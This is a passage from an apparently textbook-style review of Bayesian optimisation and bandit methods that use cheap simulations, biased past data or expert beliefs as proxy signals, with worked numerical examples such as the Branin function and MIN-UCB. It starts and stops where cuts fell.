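FICBO's clearest weakness is in handling smooth signals that rank designs wrongly across the whole range. The formulas of the two families suggest why. Before distortion, every simulated source correlates positively with its objective, so a source can tend to rank designs in reverse only if a smooth bias or a complete failure happens to run against the objective. Users can add such sources to the training, and Blumer and colleagues encourage them to adapt the families to the feedback they expect. They would have to retrain the network, and judging by IMBUE, it might then make less use of good sources.

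## Cheap simulations that misplace the best design

The signals so far used none of the time available for experiments, and the optimiser usually had a value for each candidate before its first test. Detailed simulations do take time. If one takes an hour and a laboratory run takes ten, ten simulations use the time of one real run, so the chemist has to decide which recipes are worth simulating. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation makes this decision part of the search. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) suggest it in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* for laboratories that can screen recipes with cheap measurements before running expensive tests.

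### One model for both kinds of test

The method fits a single Gaussian process to the cheap and true results together. In the simplest version, the covariance between the true value of one design and the cheap value of another is the similarity of the two designs multiplied by r, the assumed correlation between the sources. A cheap result therefore affects predictions of the true value in the same way as a true result, but less strongly.

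For example, suppose that true and simulated values both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the model assumes a correlation of r = 0.9 between them. If a simulation of one recipe gives 2, the model predicts a true value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for it, with a standard deviation of 0.44. For a close variant, whose similarity to the recipe is 0.8, the model predicts 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44.

The acquisition function then has to pick a source as well as a design. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, use a version of expected improvement that scores each pair as

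score = expected improvement × correlation with the true value / cost

A true test has a correlation of 1 and a cost of 1, and a cheap query has a cost of c relative to the true test. For any given design, the cheap query therefore scores higher whenever the model's correlation exceeds c. If a simulation costs a tenth as much as a laboratory run, a correlation of 0.11 is enough. Once the optimiser has simulated a design, simulating it again would add little information. The correlation between the parts of the cheap and true values that are still unknown drops, and another design or a true test scores higher.

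Other rules divide the information a query would give about the best achievable true value by the resources the query uses. They make the same trade-off and depend just as much on the assumed correlation.

### When the assumed correlation is wrong

If the simulation in the example is unrelated to the real reaction, the recipe's expected true value is still 0, but the model predicts 1.8, about four of its standard deviations above 0. The error also spreads to the close variant and every other similar recipe. A true test of the simulated recipe corrects the predictions for that recipe and its neighbours, but misleading simulations elsewhere still distort other predictions. To remove their influence everywhere, the optimiser has to lower its estimate of r, which requires enough true tests to compare with the simulations.

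A widely used covariance formula makes this harder. Both Mikkola and colleagues and Sabanza-Gil and colleagues use it, and it replaces the single number r. Each source gets a level ℓ between 0 and 1, and the covariance between sources with levels ℓ and ℓ′ is the similarity of the designs multiplied by

a + (1 − ℓ)^(1+δ) · (1 − ℓ′)^(1+δ)

The software estimates the constants a and δ from the data. Mikkola and colleagues assign the true objective level 1, so the second term is zero whenever the true objective is one of the two sources. The formula then describes a cheap simulation whose value equals the true value plus an independent error. The correlation between the two values is the standard deviation of the true values divided by that of the simulated values.

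This correlation can never be negative, and it can be close to zero only if the simulation's values vary far more than the true ones. A correlation of 0.2, for example, requires five times the spread. The model therefore assigns a high correlation to an unrelated simulation whose values vary about as much as the true ones, and the optimiser can correct this error only by distorting its other estimates.

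Mikkola and colleagues varied the level of the cheap source by hand. With a = 1 and δ = 0, levels of 0.1 and 0.8 correspond to correlations of 0.74 and 0.98. When the source was irrelevant, raising the level made the search fail. Too high a level also hurt the search when the source was relevant, and the best setting was around 0.1.

In another test, the cheap source returned the negative of the objective at a tenth of the cost. A searcher who knew this could have reversed the sign to recover the objective. The joint model can't represent a negative correlation, so it could not use the source in this way.

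### The Branin function with one term changed

The Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs, lets researchers misplace the best design by a controlled amount. With both inputs between 0 and 15, and lower values better, the true objective is

f(x₁, x₂) = q² + 9.6 · cos x₁ + 10

q = x₂ − 0.129x₁² + 1.59x₁ − 6

The squared term is zero along a curve, and the cosine is lowest at x₁ = 3.14 and x₁ = 9.42. The two best designs lie where the curve crosses these values. Blumer and colleagues use the cheap version

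f_cheap = f − (d + 0.5) · q²

where d is the mismatch. The squared term has a weight of 1 in the objective and 0.5 − d in the cheap version, so the mismatch halves it at d = 0, removes it at d = 0.5 and reverses it at d = 0.75. The table gives the consequences, worked out from the formulas. For comparison, the objective is 0.4 at its best, about 50 on average and about 213 at its worst.

| d | Weight of the squared term | Correlation with the objective | Design with the best cheap value | True value there |
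|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Both true optima | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | x₁ = 3.14 or 9.42, any x₂ | 0.4 to 162 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.79 | x₁ ≈ 3.6, x₂ = 15 | About 172 |

At d = 0, the proxy distorts the values but leaves both optima in place. At d = 0.5, it depends only on x₁, like the expert who sees one input, but its optima are still at the correct values of x₁. Its correlation with the true objective is close to zero because x₂ accounts for most of the variation. Still, the 30 candidates with the best proxy values would include the best of 300 more than 90% of the time.

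At d = 0.75, the cheap version gives better values to designs farther from the curve where the good designs lie. The 30 candidates with the best cheap values would typically all have worse true values than the average candidate. Reversing the signal would help a little, but the design with the worst cheap value has a true value of about 20, which is still well short of the optimum.

Blumer and colleagues ran their comparison at all three settings, again with a free signal for every candidate. They plot the results without giving numerical values. At d = 0, the methods that used the signal benefited strongly. At d = 0.5, learned trust (FICBO) remained competitive. At d = 0.75, the signal pulled the methods that relied heavily on it towards poor regions, most noticeably a naive baseline.

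The scale of the proxy signal adds to the damage. Blumer and colleagues' reweighting formula gives the design with the best proxy value at d = 0.75 about 470 times the weight of a true optimum at the first test, and still 1.9 times at the tenth. In the reactor task, the comparable ratio at the first test was at most 1.7.

### Paying for useless queries

A bad source can misdirect the search even if its queries are free, and if they use up part of the budget, they also leave fewer true tests. Mikkola and colleagues compared a joint method with ordinary search on the six-input Hartmann-6 function, with c = 0.2 and each search starting from 30 true results and 24 cheap ones. The joint method beat ordinary search when the cheap source was relevant, but never caught up when it was irrelevant.

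The relevant cheap source helped because queries to it ruled out poor regions early. The joint method still sent a large share of its queries to the irrelevant source, the Rosenbrock function, so it had not learned to avoid that source.

The joint method kept querying the useless source even when queries cost more. At c = 0.8, where a query to that source costs almost as much as a true test, one version of the method spent 82% of its budget on it and another spent 42%. With a budget of 50 true tests, spending 82% leaves only nine. The acquisition rule divides by cost to avoid such queries, but a model that overestimates the correlation also overestimates the value of each query.

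Adding more sources did not necessarily help either. On Hartmann-6 with three cheap sources (one good, one poor and one irrelevant), the ordinary joint methods made about 40% of their queries to sources that were irrelevant or not worth their cost. On a similar problem based on Branin, one joint method made only 26% of its queries to irrelevant sources and spent half its budget on the good source. The robust version described next did about as well as that method on the Branin problem.

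### A fallback to ordinary search

Mikkola and colleagues proposed a rule that can be added to any joint method based on Gaussian processes. It keeps an ordinary search running alongside the joint one, and uses the joint search's proposals only when skipping the ordinary test seems safe. Each round has these steps:

1. **Two models.** The joint model learns from all the true and cheap results. The ordinary model learns from true results and from the stand-ins described in step 4. The joint model proposes a design and a source, and the ordinary model proposes a design for a true test.
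2. **The uncertainty test.** The rule checks how uncertain the joint model is about the true value of the ordinary model's design. If the standard deviation is above a threshold, the optimiser runs the ordinary model's test.
3. **The relevance test.** The rule estimates how much information the joint model's query would give about the best achievable true value, per unit of cost. If the amount is below a second threshold, the optimiser again runs the ordinary model's test.
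4. **Stand-in observations.** If the proposal passes both tests, the optimiser runs the joint model's query. The ordinary model receives the joint model's prediction for its own design, as though the true test had taken place.

Both models receive the result of each true test. The optimiser also reserves enough budget for a final true test of the design with the best predicted value among those the joint model is fairly certain about. Without this test, the best design might have only a stand-in.

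Suppose the ordinary model selects a recipe at 90 °C for the next run. If the joint model can already predict the yield to within a percentage point from simulations and earlier runs, the chemist would learn very little from doing the run. She can record the prediction and use the time to simulate a different recipe. If the joint model's prediction is uncertain, she does the run.

Both thresholds were 0.1 in most of the experiments. The rule kept the search close to ordinary search when the source for Hartmann-6 was irrelevant, but still used cheap queries to speed up convergence when the source was relevant. The rule also worked on a practical task, tuning a program that predicts diabetes progression, where the cheap source trained 10 decision trees instead of 100. With one acquisition function, the robust search converged faster than ordinary search and stayed close to the joint method.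 With another, it behaved more like ordinary search and fell behind the joint method in the second half of the budget, so the rule can underuse a good source.

### The no-harm theorem

Mikkola and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse than ordinary search their method can be. If both searches recommend the best design they have actually tested, then

regret of the robust search ≤ regret of ordinary search + ε · max(T · M · n^(T+1), 2)

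Here T is the number of true tests the budget would buy and n is the number of inputs. M measures how strongly a change in the data moves the next proposal, and is at least 1. The robust search gets one extra true test. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a probability q, which together set the uncertainty threshold:

threshold = ε / √(−2 · ln(1 − q))

For ε = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.05. The inequality then holds with probability 0.9, minus the chance that the objective is steeper than the proof assumes. With a threshold of zero, the method would never accept a cheap query, so it would be the same as ordinary search.

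A stand-in may be wrong by up to ε, which shifts the ordinary model's next proposal. The shifted design gives a different result, which moves the following proposal further away. The difficulty is the exponent in the bound, which arises because the proof allows this gap to grow by a factor in every round. The table shows the extra regret that the theorem permits with ε = 0.1 and M at its minimum of 1.

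| True tests (T) | Two inputs | Six inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 389 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 360 million |

Mikkola and colleagues rescale their functions to run from 0 to 1, so a bound that permits regret above 1 guarantees nothing. They say the bound is useful in practice only in the first rounds. They also point out that it assumes the worst case, where the optimiser accepts every joint proposal, so the real gap should be smaller.

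The assumptions matter at least as much as the exponent. The proof assumes that the objective and the cheap sources are drawn from the joint Gaussian process with a known covariance, so the model must already be right about how the sources relate. If it assumes r = 0.995, a single noise-free simulation lowers the standard deviation of a true value from 1 to 0.1, which passes an uncertainty test with a threshold of 0.1. If the simulation is actually unrelated to the objective, the stand-in may easily be wrong by 1 or more.

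In practice, much of the protection comes from the relevance test. When Mikkola and colleagues set the relevance threshold to zero and loosened the uncertainty test, the robust search soon behaved like the ordinary joint method, however irrelevant the source was. The theorem does not specify the relevance threshold. They chose 0.1, about 15% of the maximum information gain, because it worked across their experiments.

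### When a cheap source pays for itself

A chemist would rather know before the search whether a simulation is worth including. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues looked for thresholds by comparing joint and ordinary search on the budget each needed to reach the same regret:

savings = (B_ordinary − B_joint) / B_ordinary

The target is the regret at which ordinary search has made 90% of its total improvement. If ordinary search needs 100 hours to reach it, savings of 0.53 mean that joint search needs 47. Negative savings mean that joint search takes longer than ordinary search. A joint search that never reaches the target scores −1. Oddly, this is higher than the −1.5 scored by a joint search that reaches the target in 50 hours when ordinary search takes 20.

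They measured how informative the source is by computing R-squared from 100 random designs. R-squared here is the share of the variation in true values that a straight-line fit to the source's values explains. It equals the square of the correlation, so an R-squared of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.89.

The table gives the average savings over 20 runs. Except in the last row, each figure is for the better of two acquisition functions.

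| Problem | c | R-squared | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, good source | 0.1 | Above 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Park function (four inputs), good source | 0.1 | Above 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Branin, poor source | 0.5 | Below 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Park function, poor source | 0.5 | Below 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Porous materials that separate xenon from krypton | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Energy of dissolving a molecule | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
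| Polarisability of molecules | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Polarisability, source made worse | 0.5 | 0.49 | −1 or 0.07 |

The proxies in the chemical tasks are realistic. For the porous materials, a 15-minute approximation replaces a 230-minute simulation. For polarisability, which describes how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud, a quantum-chemical calculation replaces a laboratory measurement.

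The fall from 0.56 to −1 in the polarisability task occurred with only one of the two acquisition functions, expected improvement. The other, based on information gain, still saved 7%. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues changed the cost and the quality of the source together in this task, so we can't separate their effects. They varied the two separately on Branin and Park, where savings generally fell as the source became more expensive or less informative. Sources with no correlation always led to losses.

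They recommend joint search if c is below about 0.1 and R-squared is above about 0.8. The limit on c is not strict, since polarisability had savings of 0.56 at c = 0.167. The savings also depend on the target. On the two test functions, they were negative for very easy targets and for the hardest one, which was to match ordinary search's final regret. Joint search may therefore help a chemist who wants a good recipe soon, but not one who wants the best possible recipe.

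The R-squared threshold is surprisingly strict, given that the signal in the example with 1,000 candidates greatly improved the expected result of ten tests even though its R-squared was only 0.25. Part of the difference is that this signal was free, and the joint model may explain some more. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues gave the true source a level of 2/3 and the cheap one a level of 1/3. With these levels and δ = 1, the covariance formula can't represent a correlation below 0.8, whatever the value of a. A model that could represent weak correlations might make better use of weak sources.

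### Is R-squared the right guide?

The Branin example is a reason to doubt R-squared as a measure of how useful a cheap source is. R-squared is 0.98 at d = 0, 0.01 at d = 0.5, where the source depends only on x₁, and 0.62 at d = 0.75, where the source is reversed. The reversed source has a much higher R-squared than the one that depends only on x₁, but it is far worse for a search that favours designs that score well on the cheap source, because squaring the correlation removes its sign.

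*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in real data. Lee and colleagues ranked candidates by the cheap value alone and ran true tests on the highest. R-squared is about 0.99 for both the porous materials and polarisability. For polarisability, this screen left a regret of at most 0.09, close to the best learned model's 0.06, but for the porous materials it left 4.52, against the best model's 0.41. Lee and colleagues stress that the two screening regrets differ by a factor of about 50, but the tasks measure different quantities, so the comparison within each task is more informative.

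The porous materials are difficult because only 2 of the 608 candidates are within 1% of the best value. A cheap simulation can rank the other 606 almost perfectly and still miss those two.

Such a source can still be useful. The porous materials gave the largest savings in Sabanza-Gil and colleagues' comparison. A source with a high R-squared can guide the optimiser to a good region, and true tests can then rank the designs there. But the benefit depends on how the search is run. When Lee and colleagues ran a standard joint Gaussian process on the same materials, with 15 cheap queries between true tests, the search ended with a regret of 6.55, worse than the screen. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues let the acquisition function choose the source, and their joint search came close to zero regret early on.

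Lee and colleagues also separated the two kinds of agreement. For the polarisability task, they built 126 artificial combinations of cheap source quality, varying R-squared independently of the overlap between the ten best candidates by the cheap measure and the ten best by the true one. They compared the standard Gaussian process with neural networks that learn from the cheap data first. The networks' advantage grew steeply as the overlap fell and hardly changed with R-squared. This is good evidence that agreement on the best candidates should guide the choice of model, but only indirect evidence about whether to use a cheap source at all, because every method in the comparison used one.

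Both measures are hard to estimate before a search. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues suggest using the initial tests to check the source, but in their runs on the test functions, the starting sample had room for only two or three tests of the true objective. Suppose a chemist runs five recipes both ways and finds a correlation of 0.9, which would just pass the R-squared threshold. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed values, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.99. With 30 recipes and the same correlation, the interval would still run from 0.80 to 0.95. Agreement among the best designs is even harder to estimate, because the chemist doesn't yet know which designs are best.

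### What newer methods do about misaligned sources

The networks in Lee and colleagues' study first learn to predict values from the approximate simulation, then learn the correction needed to match the true values in a second stage. The correction can vary by region, so the model does not need a single correlation for the whole space. On the porous materials, the best of these networks did far better than the standard joint Gaussian process.

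Part of this advantage does not come from the proxy. In a task on organic solar cells, where R-squared was only 0.02, the best network still beat the standard Gaussian process, with a regret of 1.89 against 3.09, because the networks are better at modelling complicated molecular descriptions. The Gaussian process did better on Branin, a smooth objective with two inputs, with regrets of 0.07 and 0.05 against 0.43 and 1.24 for the best networks. Lee and colleagues also found that the standard Gaussian process was a weak baseline. In the 126 artificial combinations, the networks mostly kept their speed advantage over the best of its variants but ended with about the same regret.

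Hossen, Javidian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Causal Priors*, try instead to model why a simulation and reality differ. Their method, RESCUE, uses existing records to learn a graph of which variables influence which others, including the choice of source, such as the simulator or the real system. It then estimates the outcome of setting the inputs to particular values and uses these estimates as the Gaussian process's starting predictions. For a mobile robot, the aim is to separate effects that also hold on the real robot from correlations that hold only in the simulator.

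Hossen and colleagues report better results than existing methods on problems in robotics, machine learning and healthcare. They also state that RESCUE's performance can be bounded relative to a search without cheap sources, which extends the idea of the no-harm theorem to problems with several objectives. But RESCUE relies on the demanding assumption that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. An unrecorded impurity that affects both a reactor's temperature and its yield would violate this assumption.

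## Past data whose bias is unknown

Unlike a chemist who can choose what to simulate next, many searchers have only a fixed set of old results, collected under other conditions. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, give the example of a company that launches a product in Singapore and has past sales data from the United States. Suppose the company must decide which of two products to offer each new customer, and it knows how well both sold in the US but not how far tastes in Singapore differ.

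This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Each product is an arm, and offering it to a customer is a pull, which gives a random reward such as the profit from that customer. Cheung and Lyu call the US results offline rewards and the Singapore results online rewards. The true objective is an arm's average online reward, the proxy signal is its average offline reward, and the systematic bias is the difference between them. Each time the company offers the worse product, its cumulative regret grows by the gap between the two products' average online rewards.

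The standard policy without past data, UCB, applies the upper-confidence-bound rule to separate arms. It tries each arm once, then always picks the arm with the largest

average reward so far + √(L / n)

where n is the number of times the policy has tried the arm, and L is a term that grows slowly with the number of customers. If rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, the policy needs on the order of log T / Δ² tests to recognise that an arm is worse by Δ, where T is the total number of customers. Each of those tests loses Δ, so the regret from that arm is on the order of log T / Δ.

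With a million customers and a gap of 0.1, UCB offers the worse product about 1,400 times, for a regret of about 140, up to a constant factor. If the company knew that the two markets were the same, each US sale would count as a test, and a few thousand of them could replace most of this exploration.

### Two markets with the same history

The company would like a policy that gains from the US data if the markets are alike and does no worse than UCB if they differ. Cheung and Lyu proved that no such policy exists unless the company knows something more about how the markets differ. Their proof compares two cases that look the same in the past data.

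| Product | US average | Singapore average, first case | Singapore average, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In the first case the US data are right and A is better, while in the second B is better. Suppose a policy relies on the US data enough that, in the first case, it tests B on an average of only 25 customers. Its regret there is 25 × 0.1 = 2.5, far less than UCB's.

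The company can't determine which case it is in from the US data, which are the same in both, or from sales of A in Singapore. Only tests of B can distinguish the two cases, and 25 tests measure B's average with a standard error of 0.2, equal to the difference between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy will therefore often treat the second case as if it were the first.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions, makes this precise. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, each test of B contributes 0.2² / 2 = 0.02, so 25 tests contribute 0.5. By a standard inequality, the probability that a policy offers B to most customers in the first case, plus the probability that it fails to do so in the second, is then at least ½ · e^(−0.5), or 0.30. The first probability is practically zero for a policy that averages 25 tests of B, so in the second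 case there is at least a 30% chance that the policy offers A to half a million or more customers and loses 0.1 on each, which makes the expected regret at least 15,000.

The company could instead ignore the US data, offer each product to 5,000 customers, and sell the winner to everyone else. The difference between the two sample averages would have a standard error of 0.02, so the company would almost always notice a gap of 0.1.

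| Policy | Regret, first case | Regret, second case |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on US data, about 25 tests of B in the first case | 2.5 | At least 15,000 |
| Ignore US data, 5,000 tests of each product | 500 | 500 |

A better rule for choosing the 25 customers would not help, because the argument applies to every rule that uses past results, including randomized rules.

Cheung and Lyu's theorem lets the gap shrink as the number of customers grows. In the first case the gap is T^(−b), with b between 0 and ½, so UCB's regret is on the order of T^b · log T. Suppose a policy improves on this by a factor that grows with T, and has a regret of at most C · T^(b−s) · log T for some constants C and s > 0. Then, for large enough T, there is a second case with identical past data where

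regret ≥ (e⁻² / 4) · T^(1−b) − C · T^(b−s) · log T

The first term dominates. With b = ¼, the regret in the second case grows at least as fast as T^(3/4), whereas UCB's grows no faster than T^(1/4) · log T.

More past data does not help. The theorem holds for any number of offline rewards. With infinitely many, the company would know the US averages exactly, but it still would not know whether B earns 0.9 or 1.1 in Singapore.

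The length of the search matters a lot, though. With 1,000 customers instead of a million, a company that sold only A could lose at most 100 in the second case, and trying both products 5,000 times would be impossible. Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, study past data without bias and reach a similar view of the trade-off. Their algorithm relies on the past data in early rounds and explores more as the search gets longer. A chemist with 30 runs is closer to the short search, where ignoring a signal also leads to large losses.

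### What a bias bound changes

The company can avoid the impossibility result if it knows a bias bound V for each product, meaning that the product's US and Singapore averages differ by at most V. A bound of 0.1 would rule out the second case above, where B's averages differ by 0.2.

Cheung and Lyu's policy, MIN-UCB, calculates two upper confidence bounds for each arm. The ordinary one uses the n online rewards alone. The other pools them with the m offline rewards, and has the radius

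√(L / (n + m)) + V · m / (n + m)

The first part covers random noise and shrinks because there are more data. The second covers the largest bias that V allows, weighted by the share of the data that is old. MIN-UCB takes the smaller of the two upper bounds for each arm and picks the arm where that bound is largest. If V is valid, both bounds lie above the arm's true average with high probability, so the smaller one does too.

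Suppose an arm has 10 online and 1,000 past rewards with equal sample averages, and L is 10. The ordinary radius is √(10/10) = 1.0. With V = 0.1, the combined radius is 0.10 + 0.10, or about 0.20, so MIN-UCB uses the past data. With V = 1, the combined radius is 0.10 + 0.99, or about 1.09, so MIN-UCB ignores the past data. The table shows what happens as online rewards accumulate, with L held at 10 for simplicity.

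| Online rewards | Ordinary radius | Combined radius, V = 0.1 | Combined radius, V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Even useful past data eventually stop helping. By 1,000 online rewards, the company can estimate more precisely from the Singapore data alone than from the pooled data. A huge archive can't make up for a loose bound either, because for a given number of online rewards, the combined radius approaches V as m grows.

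A bias bound can make past data useful even when they rank the best arm last. In one of Cheung and Lyu's experiments, four arms had online averages of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and past averages of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If the company knows that the past averages of the last three arms are off by at most 0.1, their online averages can be at most 0.7. The company can then drop those arms once it learns that the first arm averages 0.8. With a bound of 0.2 or more, the limit rises to at least 0.8, so the past data no longer rule them out.

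The results, averaged over 100 runs, fit this account. MIN-UCB did well when the bounds were tight and about as well as UCB when they were loose. Two policies that always pooled the past data were less consistent.

The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. In Cheung and Lyu's regret bound, each past reward from an inferior arm replaces

max(1 − (V + past average − online average) / Δ, 0)²

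online tests. Take an arm that is worse than the best by Δ = 0.3, with V = 0.1. If its past average is 0.1 too high, each past reward is worth about 0.11 of a test. If it is 0.1 too low, each is worth a full test, because an overly pessimistic record helps the company discard an arm that deserves it. Cheung and Lyu also proved a nearly matching lower limit on regret, so a policy with the same bias bound can't do much better unless it does badly elsewhere.

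In the first case of the Singapore example, where the US data have no bias, any bound V below 0.1 would help. But a guarantee that covers every possible gap between the products improves on UCB's only if V is well below √(K/T), where K is the number of arms. For two products and a million customers, √(K/T) is about 0.0014.

In a later version of the paper, *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data*, Cheung and Lyu extend MIN-UCB to problems where each decision combines several arms.

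A single bound on the bias may also be too crude when arms share features. US data could be a reliable guide to how price affects sales but a poor one to how colour does. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) constructs three problems with the same past data and the same overall bias bound. In one, a fixed choice has no regret. The other two differ in the sign of a hidden bias, and every policy has substantial regret in at least one of them. The paper's version of MIN-UCB therefore takes a separate bias bound for each direction in the space of features.

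Han and colleagues also let the algorithm estimate these limits during the search. The estimates include the uncertainty of the new tests, so they are loose early on, when tight limits would help most. If they stay loose, the algorithm has the same regret rate as a search without past data.

### Finding the best arm

A chemist who will keep only one recipe wants to identify the best one in as few trial runs as possible, and the yield of each run doesn't matter to her. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) studied this version of the problem in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*. The algorithm must name the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of error, and should use as few online tests as possible.

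Yang and colleagues also state an impossibility result for this setting. If a method saves tests when the past data are accurate, there is a misleading case where it needs more tests than a method without past data. Their statement is narrower than Cheung and Lyu's because it limits the amount of past data on the second arm, and the past data differ between the two cases. The published proof is also weak, because it never uses the assumption that the method saves tests when the past data are accurate. As written, it would apply equally to a method that ignores past data.

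A simpler argument from one of their lemmas is more convincing. Suppose the company accepts a 5% risk of error, whatever the bias. The same US data could occur if B's average in Singapore were just above A's, so the company must test B often enough to rule this out. Without a bound on the bias, that takes at least 424 tests of B on average in the first case above, however many US sales the company has on record.

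Yang and colleagues' algorithm, LUCB-H, again relies on a bias bound. It extends LUCB, an existing method for finding the best arm, and each round works as follows:

1. It calculates an upper and a lower confidence bound for each arm from the online data, and another pair from the pooled data with the correction for bias.
2. It keeps the smaller upper bound and the larger lower bound.
3. It finds the two arms with the highest upper bounds. If the lower bound of the first is at least as high as the upper bound of the second, it stops and names the first.
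4. Otherwise it tests both arms and repeats the process.

In experiments with five arms and 1,000 repetitions, LUCB-H needed far fewer tests than LUCB when the past data exaggerated the best arm's lead, and about as many when the data hid that lead. When the data were misleading for some arms and helpful for others, LUCB-H saved tests mainly on the arms with helpful data.

Yang and colleagues also tried bias bounds that were too low. Low bounds for inferior arms did little harm, and LUCB-H remained competitive with bounds of 0.1 and 0.15 when the true difference was 0.2. A low bound for the best arm was more serious and could make LUCB-H do worse than LUCB. In one of their set-ups, the best arm earns 0.8 but has a past average of 0.4. With a bound of 0.1, the algorithm would calculate that this arm earns at most about 0.5, less than two of the others, and might stop testing it. A bound that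 is too high only wastes some of the past data, so it is safer to guess high, especially for arms that could be the best.

Cheung and Lyu, and Yang and colleagues, mention statistical estimators and cross-validation as ways to get the bound V, but these methods need data that show how the two settings differ. Earlier launches in both countries would be a natural source. The company can't learn a tight V from a handful of tests in the current search, because the theorem rules out any policy that could.

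### Why an optimiser can still learn how far to trust a source

FICBO, the optimiser that Blumer and colleagues trained on simulated good and bad sources, has no bias bound, yet it often beat a search without the signal. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst case, because FICBO is designed to do well on average over the kinds of sources it was trained on.

In the Singapore example, a company that always sells A has no regret in the first case and a regret of 100,000 in the second, while ignoring the US data gives 500 in both. If fewer than one launch in 200 reverses the ranking, always selling A has the lower average regret, despite its much higher worst-case regret. An adaptive policy could do better than either by testing B a moderate number of times. The right number depends on how often reversals happen, which the company can't learn from the US data for these two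 products.

FICBO also assumes that errors have some structure. In its training tasks, similar designs tend to have similar errors, so one disappointing test is evidence about many candidates. Cheung and Lyu's theorem allows a separate bias for every arm, so testing A reveals nothing about the bias of B. If the company knew that the difference between Singapore and US customers' spending was the same for every product, the US ranking would be correct and the second case could not arise. Like a bias bound, this knowledge would let the company make use of the US data.

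Another way around the theorem is to accept a limited loss with some sources in return for a gain with others, as in the no-harm theorem for cheap simulations. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2025), in *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data*, studied a firm that sets prices using old sales records. They proved that without knowledge of the bias, no policy can improve on the usual worst-case regret, which grows as √T. Their own policy, which doesn't need a bound on the bias, first tries high and low prices at random to estimate how demand responds. If this estimate is close to the one from the old records, the policy uses the records from then on. Otherwise it switches to an ordinary search.

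The test phase lasts on the order of T^α rounds, with α below ½. The table gives the resulting regret rates for a million customers when the old records are plentiful and varied. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures show only orders of magnitude.

| True bias | Ignore the records | Short test (α = 0.25) | Longer test (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 1,000 | 32 | 250 |
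| Just too small to detect | 1,000 | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| Large | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A large bias does little harm because the test detects it. The worst bias is one that the test just fails to detect, since the firm then relies on slightly wrong prices for the rest of the search. A longer test reduces this loss but also reduces the gain from good records. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 5,000 rounds. Their policy beat an ordinary search when the bias was small, did worse at intermediate values, and matched the ordinary search when the bias was large.

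Using old data without a safeguard against bias is riskier. In another of their experiments, one policy pooled old and new data without correction, and another used the old data as the starting beliefs of a Bayesian search. Both accumulated regret faster than searches that ignored the old data. A policy given a bias bound 10% above the true bias beat all of these. When the bound was ten times the true bias, the policy did about as well as an ordinary search.

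A searcher has more options if the source keeps producing signals during the search. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) describes a policy that improves on UCB whatever the size of the bias, without needing a bound on it. The policy receives predicted rewards alongside true rewards in the new setting, so it can measure their correlation there. The US sales records contain no such pairs because they include no Singapore customers.

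## Beliefs of experts and language models about where the best design lies

A searcher without any past data may still have a good idea of where to look. Many people who train neural networks with the Adam optimiser know that a learning rate near 0.001 tends to work well, even if they can't predict how accurate the network will be. Such a belief is also a proxy signal, because it scores every design by how likely that design is to be the best.

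### Multiplying by a belief that fades

Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, let the searcher state this belief as a probability distribution π(x) over designs. They multiply each candidate's acquisition score by the belief, raised to a power that shrinks with every test:

score at test n = acquisition score × π(x)^(β/n)

The constant β represents the searcher's confidence in the belief. Hvarfner and colleagues set it to a tenth of the planned number of tests. The reweighting baseline in Blumer and colleagues' experiments works in much the same way.

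A chemist with 30 runs would therefore use β = 3. Suppose she thinks a hot recipe is only a tenth as likely as her favourite to be the best, but the model's expected improvement is 2 for the hot recipe and 1 for the favourite. Only the ratio of her beliefs affects the ranking, so her belief in the favourite can be set to 1 and her belief in the hot recipe to 0.1. The table keeps the expected improvements fixed to show the effect of the schedule alone.

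| Test | Power β/n | Multiplier for the hot recipe | Score of the hot recipe | Score of the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 1 |

The hot recipe overtakes the favourite at the tenth test. In a real search this could happen sooner, because the favourite's expected improvement would drop once the chemist tested it.

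Like the reweighting baseline, this method reduces the belief's influence at the same rate whether the belief is right or wrong. Hvarfner and colleagues found that a larger β generally improved the search when the belief was good but slowed its recovery when the belief was bad.

They also proved a guarantee for searches that use expected improvement with a kernel fixed in advance. After n tests, the worst-case bound on simple regret is at most

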